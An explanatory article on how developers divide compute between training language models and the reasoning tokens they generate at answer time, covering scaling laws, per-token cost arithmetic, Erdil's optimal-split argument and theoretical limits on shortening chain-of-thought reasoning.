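# The trade-off between training compute and test-time tokens in language models

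## Training compute, test-time tokens and the claim that links them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The network's output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have many billions of them.

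Developers can get better answers from a language model by using more computation, or compute, in training, which sets the model's parameters. They can also leave the parameters alone and let the model generate more tokens for each question, so that it works through the problem at length or tries several times. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls these training scaling and inference scaling. The compute used to produce answers is also commonly called test-time compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the choice to an employer's decision between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each task. Better-trained staff may also need less time. Whether better-trained language models likewise need fewer tokens, and how many fewer, affects how a developer should divide a fixed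 stock of chips between training and answering questions.

### Pre-training, loss and scaling laws

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. It uses on the order of 10 trillion tokens of text, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. At every position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. The result is a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

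Researchers measure a base model by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.1 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 10, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally probable tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every word twice the probability would have a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training, so that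 memorised passages do not lower the result. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training text, and the formulas that describe the fall go by the name of scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model named Chinchilla. In the notation of Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, it reads

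L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Researchers estimate the constants from a grid of smaller training runs. For a fixed training budget, the lowest loss comes from raising N and D together, each roughly as the square root of the budget, and practitioners have turned this into a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Training by this rule is "compute-optimal" or "Chinchilla-optimal". The word "law" promises rather too much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, describes scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, so a fit to one kind of network and one body of text need not carry over to another.

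### Post-training, reasoning and effort settings

A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or answer questions until post-training teaches it to. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Raschka, the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. The model still learned to write out its steps, backtrack and correct mistakes.

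That intermediate text consists of reasoning tokens, which a model writes while it works on a problem and before it gives its final answer. Models that do this routinely are called reasoning models. The network generates a reasoning token in the same way as any other token, with the same amount of computation. Developers now let users adjust how many the model generates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three sizes, each with five or six effort settings that make the model use more or fewer reasoning tokens. On the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56 at the "high" setting, 58 at "xhigh" and 59 at "max". GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model from the same family, scored 55 at "max", one point below Sol at "high".

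Loss measures the raw pre-trained model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two products can therefore have the same loss and very different abilities. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits largely to reinforcement learning.

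The balance between training compute and test-time tokens has shifted twice. Up to 2024, progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, though in January 2025 Ord observed that this approach had run into difficulties after GPT-4 and that nobody had yet released a much larger model. OpenAI announced o1, the model that popularised reasoning, in September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* dates a speed-up in capabilities to about that time, but more test-time compute, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, so we cannot tell from the timing which of them caused the speed-up. By October 2025, Ord was working out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* what a lasting move from pre-training to inference would mean for regulators. Then pre-training picked up again. In the loss figures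 that OpenAI published in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 on, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

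### What a training run and an answer cost

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single multiplications or additions. In a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2N. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N operations per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, adds the two to get the usual factor of six. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, while generating a token takes only about 2N because it needs no backward pass. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) credits both approximations to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

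A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, trains on 1.4 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Each token the model then generates takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰), or 140 billion operations, so a short reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ and a long reasoned answer of 20,000 tokens takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Either is a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a popular model generates many answers. After 210 million of the long ones, or 4.2 trillion generated tokens, the model has used as much compute in answering as in training. The two are always equal when the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever its size, because the number of parameters, N, appears in both formulas and cancels out.

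The 2N rule is only approximate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller expression for networks that keep the same proportions as they grow. It multiplies 2N by the sum of one and two terms, which depend on context length and vocabulary size. Both terms shrink as N grows. The context-length term matters especially for reasoning because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so *Scale or Reason?* (2025) adds up the compute for an answer token by token, using the context length at each step. A small model that reasons at great length therefore uses somewhat more compute than the 2N rule suggests.

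Many current models also use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, N in the 2N rule should be the number of active parameters. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a tool for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, uses the parameter count of the corresponding dense model, the one without the extra experts, in both formulas.

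In compute-optimal training, where the number of training tokens, D, is about 20 times the number of parameters, N, the run takes about 120N² operations. N therefore grows as the square root of the training compute, and the compute needed to generate each token grows in proportion to N. Ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times as much compute per generated token. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Epoch AI found much the same pattern in language models published since 2012. The compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute, though individual models vary a good deal.

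### Tokens per answer, cost per token, cost per answer

When people call one model more efficient than another, they may mean that it uses fewer tokens per answer, less compute per token, or less compute per answer. Tokens per answer include the model's reasoning. Compute per token is about 2N FLOPs for a model with N parameters, and compute per answer is the product of the other two quantities.

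A model that uses fewer tokens per answer can easily use more compute. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters solves a problem in 10,000 tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters needs 50,000. The larger model uses a fifth of the tokens but twice the compute, 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations against 7 × 10¹⁴. Effort settings change only the tokens per answer. If the model makes several attempts, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts the tokens of the question once and multiplies the generated tokens by the number of attempts. When the developer of a commercial model keeps its parameter count secret, outsiders can count tokens and look up prices, but a price per token includes a profit margin and is an uncertain guide to compute.

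### Three ways to strengthen pre-training

"A stronger base model" usually means one with lower loss. A developer can lower the loss by making the model larger (raising N in the scaling law), training it on more tokens (raising D), or improving the data or training algorithms (obtaining better constants). These methods affect cost differently, as a few changes to the 70-billion-parameter model show.

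| Change | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Ten times the training tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Ten times the compute, split compute-optimally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹¹ |
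| Better data or algorithms | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

A larger model makes each generated token more expensive, but training on more text does not. Training a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal rule prescribes is called overtraining, and Roberts and colleagues note that developers do it deliberately with the smaller models in a family to keep down the cost of each query. However, more text shrinks only the third term of the scaling law, so a small model's loss can never fall below E + A/Nᵅ, however long it trains.

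Better data and algorithms can improve a model without more training compute, and they have been a large source of gains. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. In practice, a new base model usually combines more compute, better data and better algorithms, and outsiders seldom learn how much each contributed. For instance, OpenAI plotted its loss figures against dates, and Raschka said he would still like to see them plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

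### The claim in three versions

Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* lists techniques that move compute between training and inference while performance stays the same. Reasoning step by step, sampling many answers and checking them, and searching through possible moves all let a developer use less compute in training and more on each answer. Overtraining and distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one, do the reverse. If a weaker model can make up for less training by generating more tokens, a better-trained model should need fewer. People who draw this conclusion may be making any of three claims, listed here in order of strength.

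1. A stronger base model solves more problems with no reasoning at all, when it must answer at once.
2. A stronger base model needs fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy on the same tasks.
3. A stronger base model costs less per answer at the same accuracy.

Version 1 is the easiest to test, and it can be true even if version 2 is false. The problems that a stronger model newly solves at a glance may be easy ones on which the weaker model spent few tokens anyway, while hard problems take as many tokens as before. Testing version 2 requires measuring both models' accuracy over a range of token counts, because a single score for each doesn't show whether the better model simply used more tokens. Ord made this objection to the first comparisons of o3 with o1, which did not compare the two at the same inference cost.

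Whether version 3 follows from version 2 depends on how the developer made the base model stronger. If the gain came from more training tokens or from better data and algorithms, with the same number of active parameters, each token takes as much compute as before, so using fewer tokens saves compute. If the gain came from a larger model, compute falls only if the number of tokens falls by a larger factor than the number of parameters rose. The compute-optimal model with 221 billion parameters in the table above has to cut its tokens by more than a factor of 3.2. If the original model needs 20,000 tokens for a hard problem and the larger one needs 10,000, version 2 is true, but each answer takes 58% more compute. If the larger one needs 4,000, each answer takes about 37% less.

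Even then, the larger model takes ten times as much compute to train. It saves roughly 10¹⁵ operations per answer, so it has to give about five billion such answers to make up for the extra 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations used in training.

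## How to divide compute when training and inference can be exchanged

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how many answers the model will give, and so does the best split between more training and more tokens per answer. Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI, works out the split that uses the least compute. It starts with a figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. A training run covers about 10 trillion tokens, and each takes three times the compute of a generated one. A year of answers and a training run therefore used similar amounts of compute, although nothing obvious prevents one from using a thousand times as much as the other.

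### Why the cheapest split is close to even

According to Erdil, a lopsided split wastes compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to answer questions with it. Suppose also that ten times the training compute would let the developer give answers of the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. The developer could then use 10 zettaFLOP on each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Another tenfold increase in training compute would bring the total back to 101, with 100 for training and 1 for inference.

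The general version works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Let β orders of magnitude more training compute make up for α orders of magnitude less inference compute, with no change in performance. If a developer now uses T on training and I on inference, then for any number t, positive or negative, the pair

T × 10ᵝᵗ and I × 10⁻ᵅᵗ

gives the same performance. Together these pairs form an equal-performance curve. Total compute is the sum of the two amounts, and its slope at t = 0 is proportional to βT − αI. If the present split is already the cheapest one on the curve, the slope there must be zero, so βT = αI. Training then takes a fraction α/(α + β) of the total and inference takes β/(α + β). Both terms of the sum curve upwards, so this point is the only minimum.

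The exchange rate α/β is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute saved by each additional order of magnitude of training compute. Total compute is lowest when training compute T equals inference compute I multiplied by this rate. For example, at an exchange rate of 2, increasing training compute by 1% adds 1% of T to the total and removes about 2% of I, so it lowers the total as long as T is less than twice I.

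Erdil's example uses that rate and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. An even split of 150 each uses more compute than necessary, because raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference by 0.2 keeps performance the same and lowers the total to about 283. With 200 on training and 100 on inference, no move along the curve lowers the total. The same step raises it to about 315, and the opposite step raises it to about 317.

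In this example, an even split uses only about 6% more compute than the best split when the exchange rate is 2, and the excess grows slowly as the rate moves away from 1.

| Exchange rate | Best share for training | Best share for inference | Share of compute an even split wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 32% |

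One use of compute exceeds the other more than tenfold at the optimum only if the rate is below 0.1 or above 10. Published estimates are far from both thresholds. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* values one order of magnitude of inference at half to one order of magnitude of pre-training, which puts the rate between 1 and 2. The rate may be lower for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. In the chart that OpenAI published with o1, Ord found that the score rose about half as steeply with reinforcement-learning compute as with inference compute. That would make the rate about 0.5 and give reinforcement learning a third of the total compute, though Epoch AI has replied that the returns to reinforcement learning may be higher.

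Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a company that raises training from 50% to 70% of its compute gets a model only 1.4 times as large, and the extra money may be better spent on serving customers. He expected training's share of compute to settle between 10% and 90%, and used 50% as a round figure. His argument is mathematically close to Erdil's, because if performance is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, the equal-performance curves have exactly the shape that Erdil assumed.

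### The break-even rule for tokens per answer

The exchange rate is measured in compute, but a developer who watches a stronger model reason sees the number of tokens. Under compute-optimal training, raising training compute by a factor F multiplies the compute per generated token by √F, so an answer takes less compute only if the number of tokens falls by more than a factor of √F. This break-even factor is about 1.4 for twice the training compute, about 3.2 for ten times and 10 for a hundred times.

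Training a model with ten times the compute raises the compute per token by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2. If the larger model needs a tenth as many tokens, compute per answer falls by only half an order of magnitude, so the exchange rate is 0.5 and a third of the compute should go to training. An even split is best when the exchange rate is 1, which requires tokens to fall by one and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. If tokens fall by a factor of less than 3.2, the larger model takes more compute both to train and to run, so for that task the developer should keep the smaller model and let it write more.

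The square root comes from the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that later work moved the best ratio from about 20 to about 25, but any fixed ratio gives the same growth. The ratio need not stay fixed, though. If the exponents on N and D in the scaling law are a and b (to keep them apart from Erdil's α and β), *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the best N grows as C^(b/(a + b)), where C is training compute. The proof substitutes D = C/N and sets the slope of the loss to zero, which is the point where a small percentage increase in N lowers the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in D. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as 0.34 and 0.28, the power is 0.45 and the break-even factor for ten times the training is 2.8. *Practical Scaling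 Laws* also puts a price on each training example, and the Chinchilla split is the limiting case in which that price is zero.

Market prices give a rough check. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared 18 models and found that the price per token rose as training cost to the power 0.43. Du interprets this as evidence that companies pass on only part of their training cost to customers. But prices would rise at about the same rate if companies passed on none of it, because models that cost more to train also tend to need more compute per token. The data can't distinguish these explanations, since the standard error of 0.20 allows an exponent anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.9, and list prices include a margin.

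A comparison of token counts tests the rule more directly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The group with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, and the other needed about 111,000. MIRI calls this a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. If both groups followed the square-root rule, the better-trained models used about 3.2 times more compute per token but about 4.5 times less in total to answer the questions. That gives an exchange rate near 0.7 and a best training share of about 40%. The better-trained models may also have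 had better data, algorithms or post-training, which would make training compute look more valuable than it is.

### When better data or algorithms bring the gain

The break-even factor equals the factor by which the active parameters grow, which is √F for only one way of using more compute. Overtraining, better data and better algorithms don't add active parameters, so the factor stays at 1 and any reduction in tokens makes answers cheaper. With overtraining, the developer still has to recover the cost of the longer run.

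For a new base model that mixes these changes, the relevant figure is the growth in active parameters, which can differ greatly from the growth in total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as Du points out, uses only 37 billion for each token. A developer could increase such a model's total parameters without increasing the compute per token, as long as the number of active parameters stayed the same.

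Better methods have little effect on the best split between training and inference compute. Suppose a new algorithm gets twice as much out of every training operation. The developer can now reach any given performance with less compute, but the exchange rate stays the same, and so do the best shares. At an exchange rate of 1, a developer matching the old system's performance would cut training and inference compute by 29% each. Cutting only training compute would leave the split uneven and save less in total.

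Not every algorithmic gain is equivalent to extra compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the wider economy, treats all algorithmic progress as if it were, and its documentation lists this as a limitation. Some advances reduce the compute needed for tasks that models could already do, while others make new tasks possible but barely reduce the compute needed for old ones. An advance of the second kind may be very valuable even if it saves no tokens on existing tasks.

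### When the exchange rate is not constant

Erdil's analysis, as a footnote explains, requires the exchange rate to hold only near the developer's actual choice. This is a problem if the rate depends on whether the developer is adding or cutting training compute, and the examples in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* suggest that it does. Overtraining a model to Chinchilla's level of performance saves one order of magnitude of inference for two of training, a rate of 0.5. Repeated sampling lets a smaller version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, match a larger one, saving one order of magnitude of training for 1.5 of inference, a rate of 1.5. If both rates applied to the same model, a developer whose training compute was between 0.5 and 1.5 times its inference compute would gain nothing by moving in either direction, so the optimum would be a range around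 an even split.

The exchange rate also depends on the task. In *GATE*, each task has a level of training compute at which a model needs the least inference to do it, and training beyond that level saves no more inference on that task. A model trained with less can compensate by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference for each missing order of magnitude of training, but only up to a limit. In one worked example, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations and allowed up to 100 times the usual inference compute can do the same tasks as a model trained with 10³¹, but further inference does not let it do more. The exchange rate may therefore be close to zero for a developer whose customers mostly ask easy questions, even though it is well above 1 on hard ones.

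*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that GATE's forecast for the whole economy gave training about 90% of effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic progress) in 2024 and 2025, rather than an even split. One reason may be that this figure counts research experiments as training. Another is that Erdil looks for the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, while the imaginary planner in GATE also trains larger models to automate tasks that no existing model can do.

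Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, mathematically solves a simplified case of repeated attempts, in which problems vary in difficulty and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as a power of k. With little training, the power is small because the model's own errors make problems of medium difficulty behave like the hardest ones. More training raises the power up to a limit set by the problems themselves. At a power of 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave 32% of the earlier failures unsolved, and at a power of 1 they leave 10%.

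Training therefore makes each later attempt more useful, which the idea of a simple exchange leaves out. Levi advises training until the power stops rising and then putting additional compute into attempts. He found the same pattern in simulations, in an image-labelling task and in a small language model fine-tuned on school mathematics. The theory covers only the last, linear layer of a network, so it is better evidence that the exchange rate changes than of where it changes in a large model.

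### Uncertain and growing demand

Erdil assumes that developers know how much customers will use a model. Epoch AI illustrates why this matters with an example in which 300 million users each ask one question a day and receive 1,000 tokens, so the model generates 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size compute-optimally takes 3.5 trillion tokens, each requiring three times as much compute as a generated token, so training uses only about a tenth as much compute as inference. At an exchange rate of 1, the developer should use a little over three times as much compute for training and cut inference compute by the same factor, which lowers total compute by 44%. For a model with few users, the developer should use less compute for training and more for inference.

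An error in forecasting demand raises total compute much less than proportionally. If a developer splits compute evenly at an exchange rate of 1, then gets twice the expected demand and cannot retrain, the total is 6% higher than it would have been with perfect foresight. If demand is ten times the forecast, or a tenth of it, the total is 74% higher. A wrong forecast can still do serious financial harm, because developers buy data centres before they know what customers will want. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He told Patel that demand largely determines the split in practice. When customers use less than a company expected, the spare chips go to research, and when they use more, research gets fewer chips.

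Spending more compute on training may also increase demand, since a better-trained model that answers more cheaply can attract more questions. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect for coal in 1865, and Rogelberg (2026) applied it to tokens in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. The evidence is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported three months later that cheaper tokens had not led buyers to rush to the best models, and that buyers were starting to treat tokens as a commodity. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economics working paper, gives preliminary estimates of short-run price elasticity just above one, which means a 10% price cut would sell slightly more than 10% more tokens and hardly change customers' total spending.

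If so, a developer who trains more should not expect inference compute to fall, because the gain comes as additional answers. The best split between training and inference stays the same, however. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives a formula that shows why. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles its output, so with a constant exchange rate c, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. For a given budget, output is greatest when training gets c/(1 + c) of it, the same fraction as Erdil's. Doubling both kinds of compute at c = 1 gives four times the output. Growing demand therefore changes how much compute a developer should buy but not how to divide it, as long as the exchange rate stays the same.

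### Compute that gets cheaper

A developer pays for training up front and for inference over the following months, when chips are usually cheaper. Erdil mentions this as a reason for inference to take more of the total. His rule can account for the price difference if it counts money instead of operations. If an operation during inference costs half as much as one during training, the cheapest plan at an exchange rate of 1 still spends equal sums on both, but the money for inference buys twice as many operations. An observer who counts only operations could wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

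Operations are also an awkward unit because inference often has to wait for data from memory, so a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many tokens it can generate. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, from November 2026, therefore accounts for memory and communication between chips. The same month, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. When chips improve faster at inference than at training, inference becomes cheaper relative to training, so the best plan uses more of it.

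Falling inference costs also shorten the time a developer has to recover the cost of training a model. Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A developer who counts on several years of heavy use will train too large a model, because customers will probably switch to a cheaper one well before those years are over.

### When the exchanges run out

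Erdil thinks his conclusion would most plausibly fail if the known exchanges "run out of steam". Each technique works over a limited range. Epoch AI expects a single technique to save about one order of magnitude of compute, and a combination to save two or three. Most combinations save less than the sum of their parts because some techniques, such as overtraining and pruning (deleting parameters after training), both work by making the model smaller. Epoch AI also points out that no amount of training can bring the compute for an original token below about one operation.

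A very popular model could reach such a limit. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP on training and 10,000 on inference, at an exchange rate of 1. With an unlimited exchange, the best plan would be 100 on each. If the exchange stops after one order of magnitude, the developer can only reach 10 on training and 1,000 on inference. Training then receives about 1% of the compute, and reallocating more won't help until someone finds a new way to use training to produce answers that take less compute. Erdil thinks such discoveries are possible but does not predict whether they will happen.

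## Why a stronger pre-trained model might need fewer tokens, and when it cannot

Erdil takes the exchange rate as given and does not explain why a better-trained model should need fewer tokens. A model uses some tokens on wrong steps and retries, some on steps that it cannot do all at once, and some on working out things that it did not learn in training. Better pre-training could save tokens of each kind, but some problems require a minimum number of written steps, which grows with the size of the problem.

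### Fewer mistakes

Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and the answer is right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves the problem on 36% of its attempts (0.98⁵⁰). A stronger model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 61%. If a checker rejects wrong answers and the model starts again, the weaker model needs 2.75 attempts on average and the stronger one 1.65. Halving the error rate per step therefore cuts token use by 40%. The reduction grows with the number of steps, from 10% for 10 steps to 87% for 200.

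These figures assume that the model discards the whole attempt after a mistake. If it detects mistakes earlier, making fewer of them saves fewer steps, as the average number of steps for the 50-step problem shows.

| After a mistake, the model | Steps at 98% | Steps at 99% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| finishes the attempt, then starts again | 137 | 83 | 40% |
| notices at once and starts again | 87 | 65 | 25% |
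| notices at once and redoes only that step | 51 | 50.5 | 1% |

Reasoning models such as R1 learn to backtrack, so after a mistake they probably come closer to redoing a single step than to starting over. But noticing mistakes takes tokens too. If the weaker model follows every step with a check of the same length, and the stronger model can do without the checks, the stronger model uses about half as many tokens.

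Making fewer mistakes may not reduce the compute per answer. Even a perfect model would cut the tokens for the 50-step problem by a factor of only 2.75. If the developer reached perfection by training compute-optimally with ten times the compute, each token would take 3.2 times as much compute, so each answer would take about 15% more.

### More steps in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many sequential operations the network can perform before it produces a token. A deeper network may therefore complete in one pass steps that a shallower network has to write out as tokens.

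*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in small transformers. The task amounts to following an object through a series of rotations and naming which of 60 orientations it ends in. Without writing out intermediate steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about the first 8, 30 and 110 rotations, however long the series was. Each doubling of depth raised the limit almost fourfold.

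Better training may help a network use the layers it has, though more training text does not add layers. For another version of the task, a one-pass method works for a series of any length, but the networks did not learn it. They answered correctly only a quarter of the time on series of 128 elements.

Networks may also fail to combine steps even when they have enough depth to do so. A four-layer network could follow 30 rotations in one pass, but when He and colleagues trained networks to write down only some of the intermediate orientations, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), networks did slightly better on a simpler task, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. They could skip intermediate results as long as they wrote down about every third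 one.

A different argument for shorter reasoning comes from Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*. They treat reasoning as a series of choices that together select one of N possible answers. The probability of a wrong choice grows with the number of options, so splitting one big choice into several small ones helps, until the errors of the small choices add up to more than the split saves. In their theory the best number of steps is

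(2/d) × ln N

where d is the number of dimensions that the model uses to represent the text. With a million possible answers, the best length is about 7 steps if d is 4 and about 5 if d is 6. Nadgir and colleagues expect larger and more capable models to represent more of a problem's dimensions and so to need fewer steps. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula, because more data reduces the error by the same factor at every length. Data would shorten the reasoning only by giving the model a richer representation.

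The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 to reason at different lengths on mathematics problems. The error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, though the hardest competition problems showed no clear best length. They rely on other people's experiments for their claim that the best length gets shorter as models get larger. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also reports this pattern within three model families.

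### Recall instead of derivation

A model that has learned a fact or a standard result can produce it directly instead of deriving it. In principle, a network could memorise the answers to problems that normally take many steps. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the example of chess, where a network could store the board position that results from each possible series of moves. The storage needed grows exponentially with the number of moves.

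A model could easily memorise all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ products of two ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise and almost 60 million times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text. Recall can therefore replace derivation for facts, well-known theorems and sub-problems that come up often. In a long calculation it can shorten the routine parts, but the model still has to work through the parts specific to that problem.

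Larger models solve more problems without reasoning. In one experiment, He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with meaningless filler and made them answer at once. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell to between 13% and 33%, and the largest model did best. Because every model lost between 52 and 60 percentage points, they conclude that the number of problems that need reasoning does not fall as models grow. The data do not establish this. A large model may solve at once some problems that a small model solves only by reasoning, and use its own reasoning on harder problems that the small model cannot solve at all. The experiment also did not compare how many tokens the models needed on the same problems.

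### What written steps make possible

The limits on saving tokens are easiest to see in a nested formula such as (2 + 3) × (7 − (4 + 1)). A person would probably work from the inside out, writing 5 × (7 − 5), then 5 × 2, then 10. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate every such formula in one pass, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

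A single transformer with five layers can evaluate formulas of any length if it writes out the steps. It performs one operation at a time and copies out the rest of the formula, so each token depends on a simple operation on the text so far. A formula twice as long takes twice as many lines, each about twice as long, so it needs about four times as many tokens. In experiments by Feng and colleagues on formulas and three other tasks, transformers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained to write the steps learned complete solutions.

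The theorem shows that every fixed network fails at some input length, but not at which one. A balanced formula with 1,000 operations has only about ten levels of nesting, and a network can in principle do all the operations on one level at the same time, so a deep network might evaluate quite long formulas in one pass. Similarly, a network can combine a series of rotations by merging neighbouring pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so 1,000 rotations take about ten rounds. For both tasks, the number of rounds still grows with the input, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Other tasks, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number, probably exhaust the layers at much shorter lengths, because nobody knows a similar shortcut for them.

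*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows more generally how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write before answering. The right-hand column below gives the approximate number of steps for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Growth in written steps | What a transformer can do | Steps for 1,000 tokens |
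|---|---|---|
| None | Problems that a fixed number of layers can solve in parallel, such as counting | 0 |
| With the logarithm of the input | At most slightly more, with no known practical example | 10 |
| In proportion to the input | Any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as following rotations | 1,000 |
| With the square of the input | Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | 1 million |
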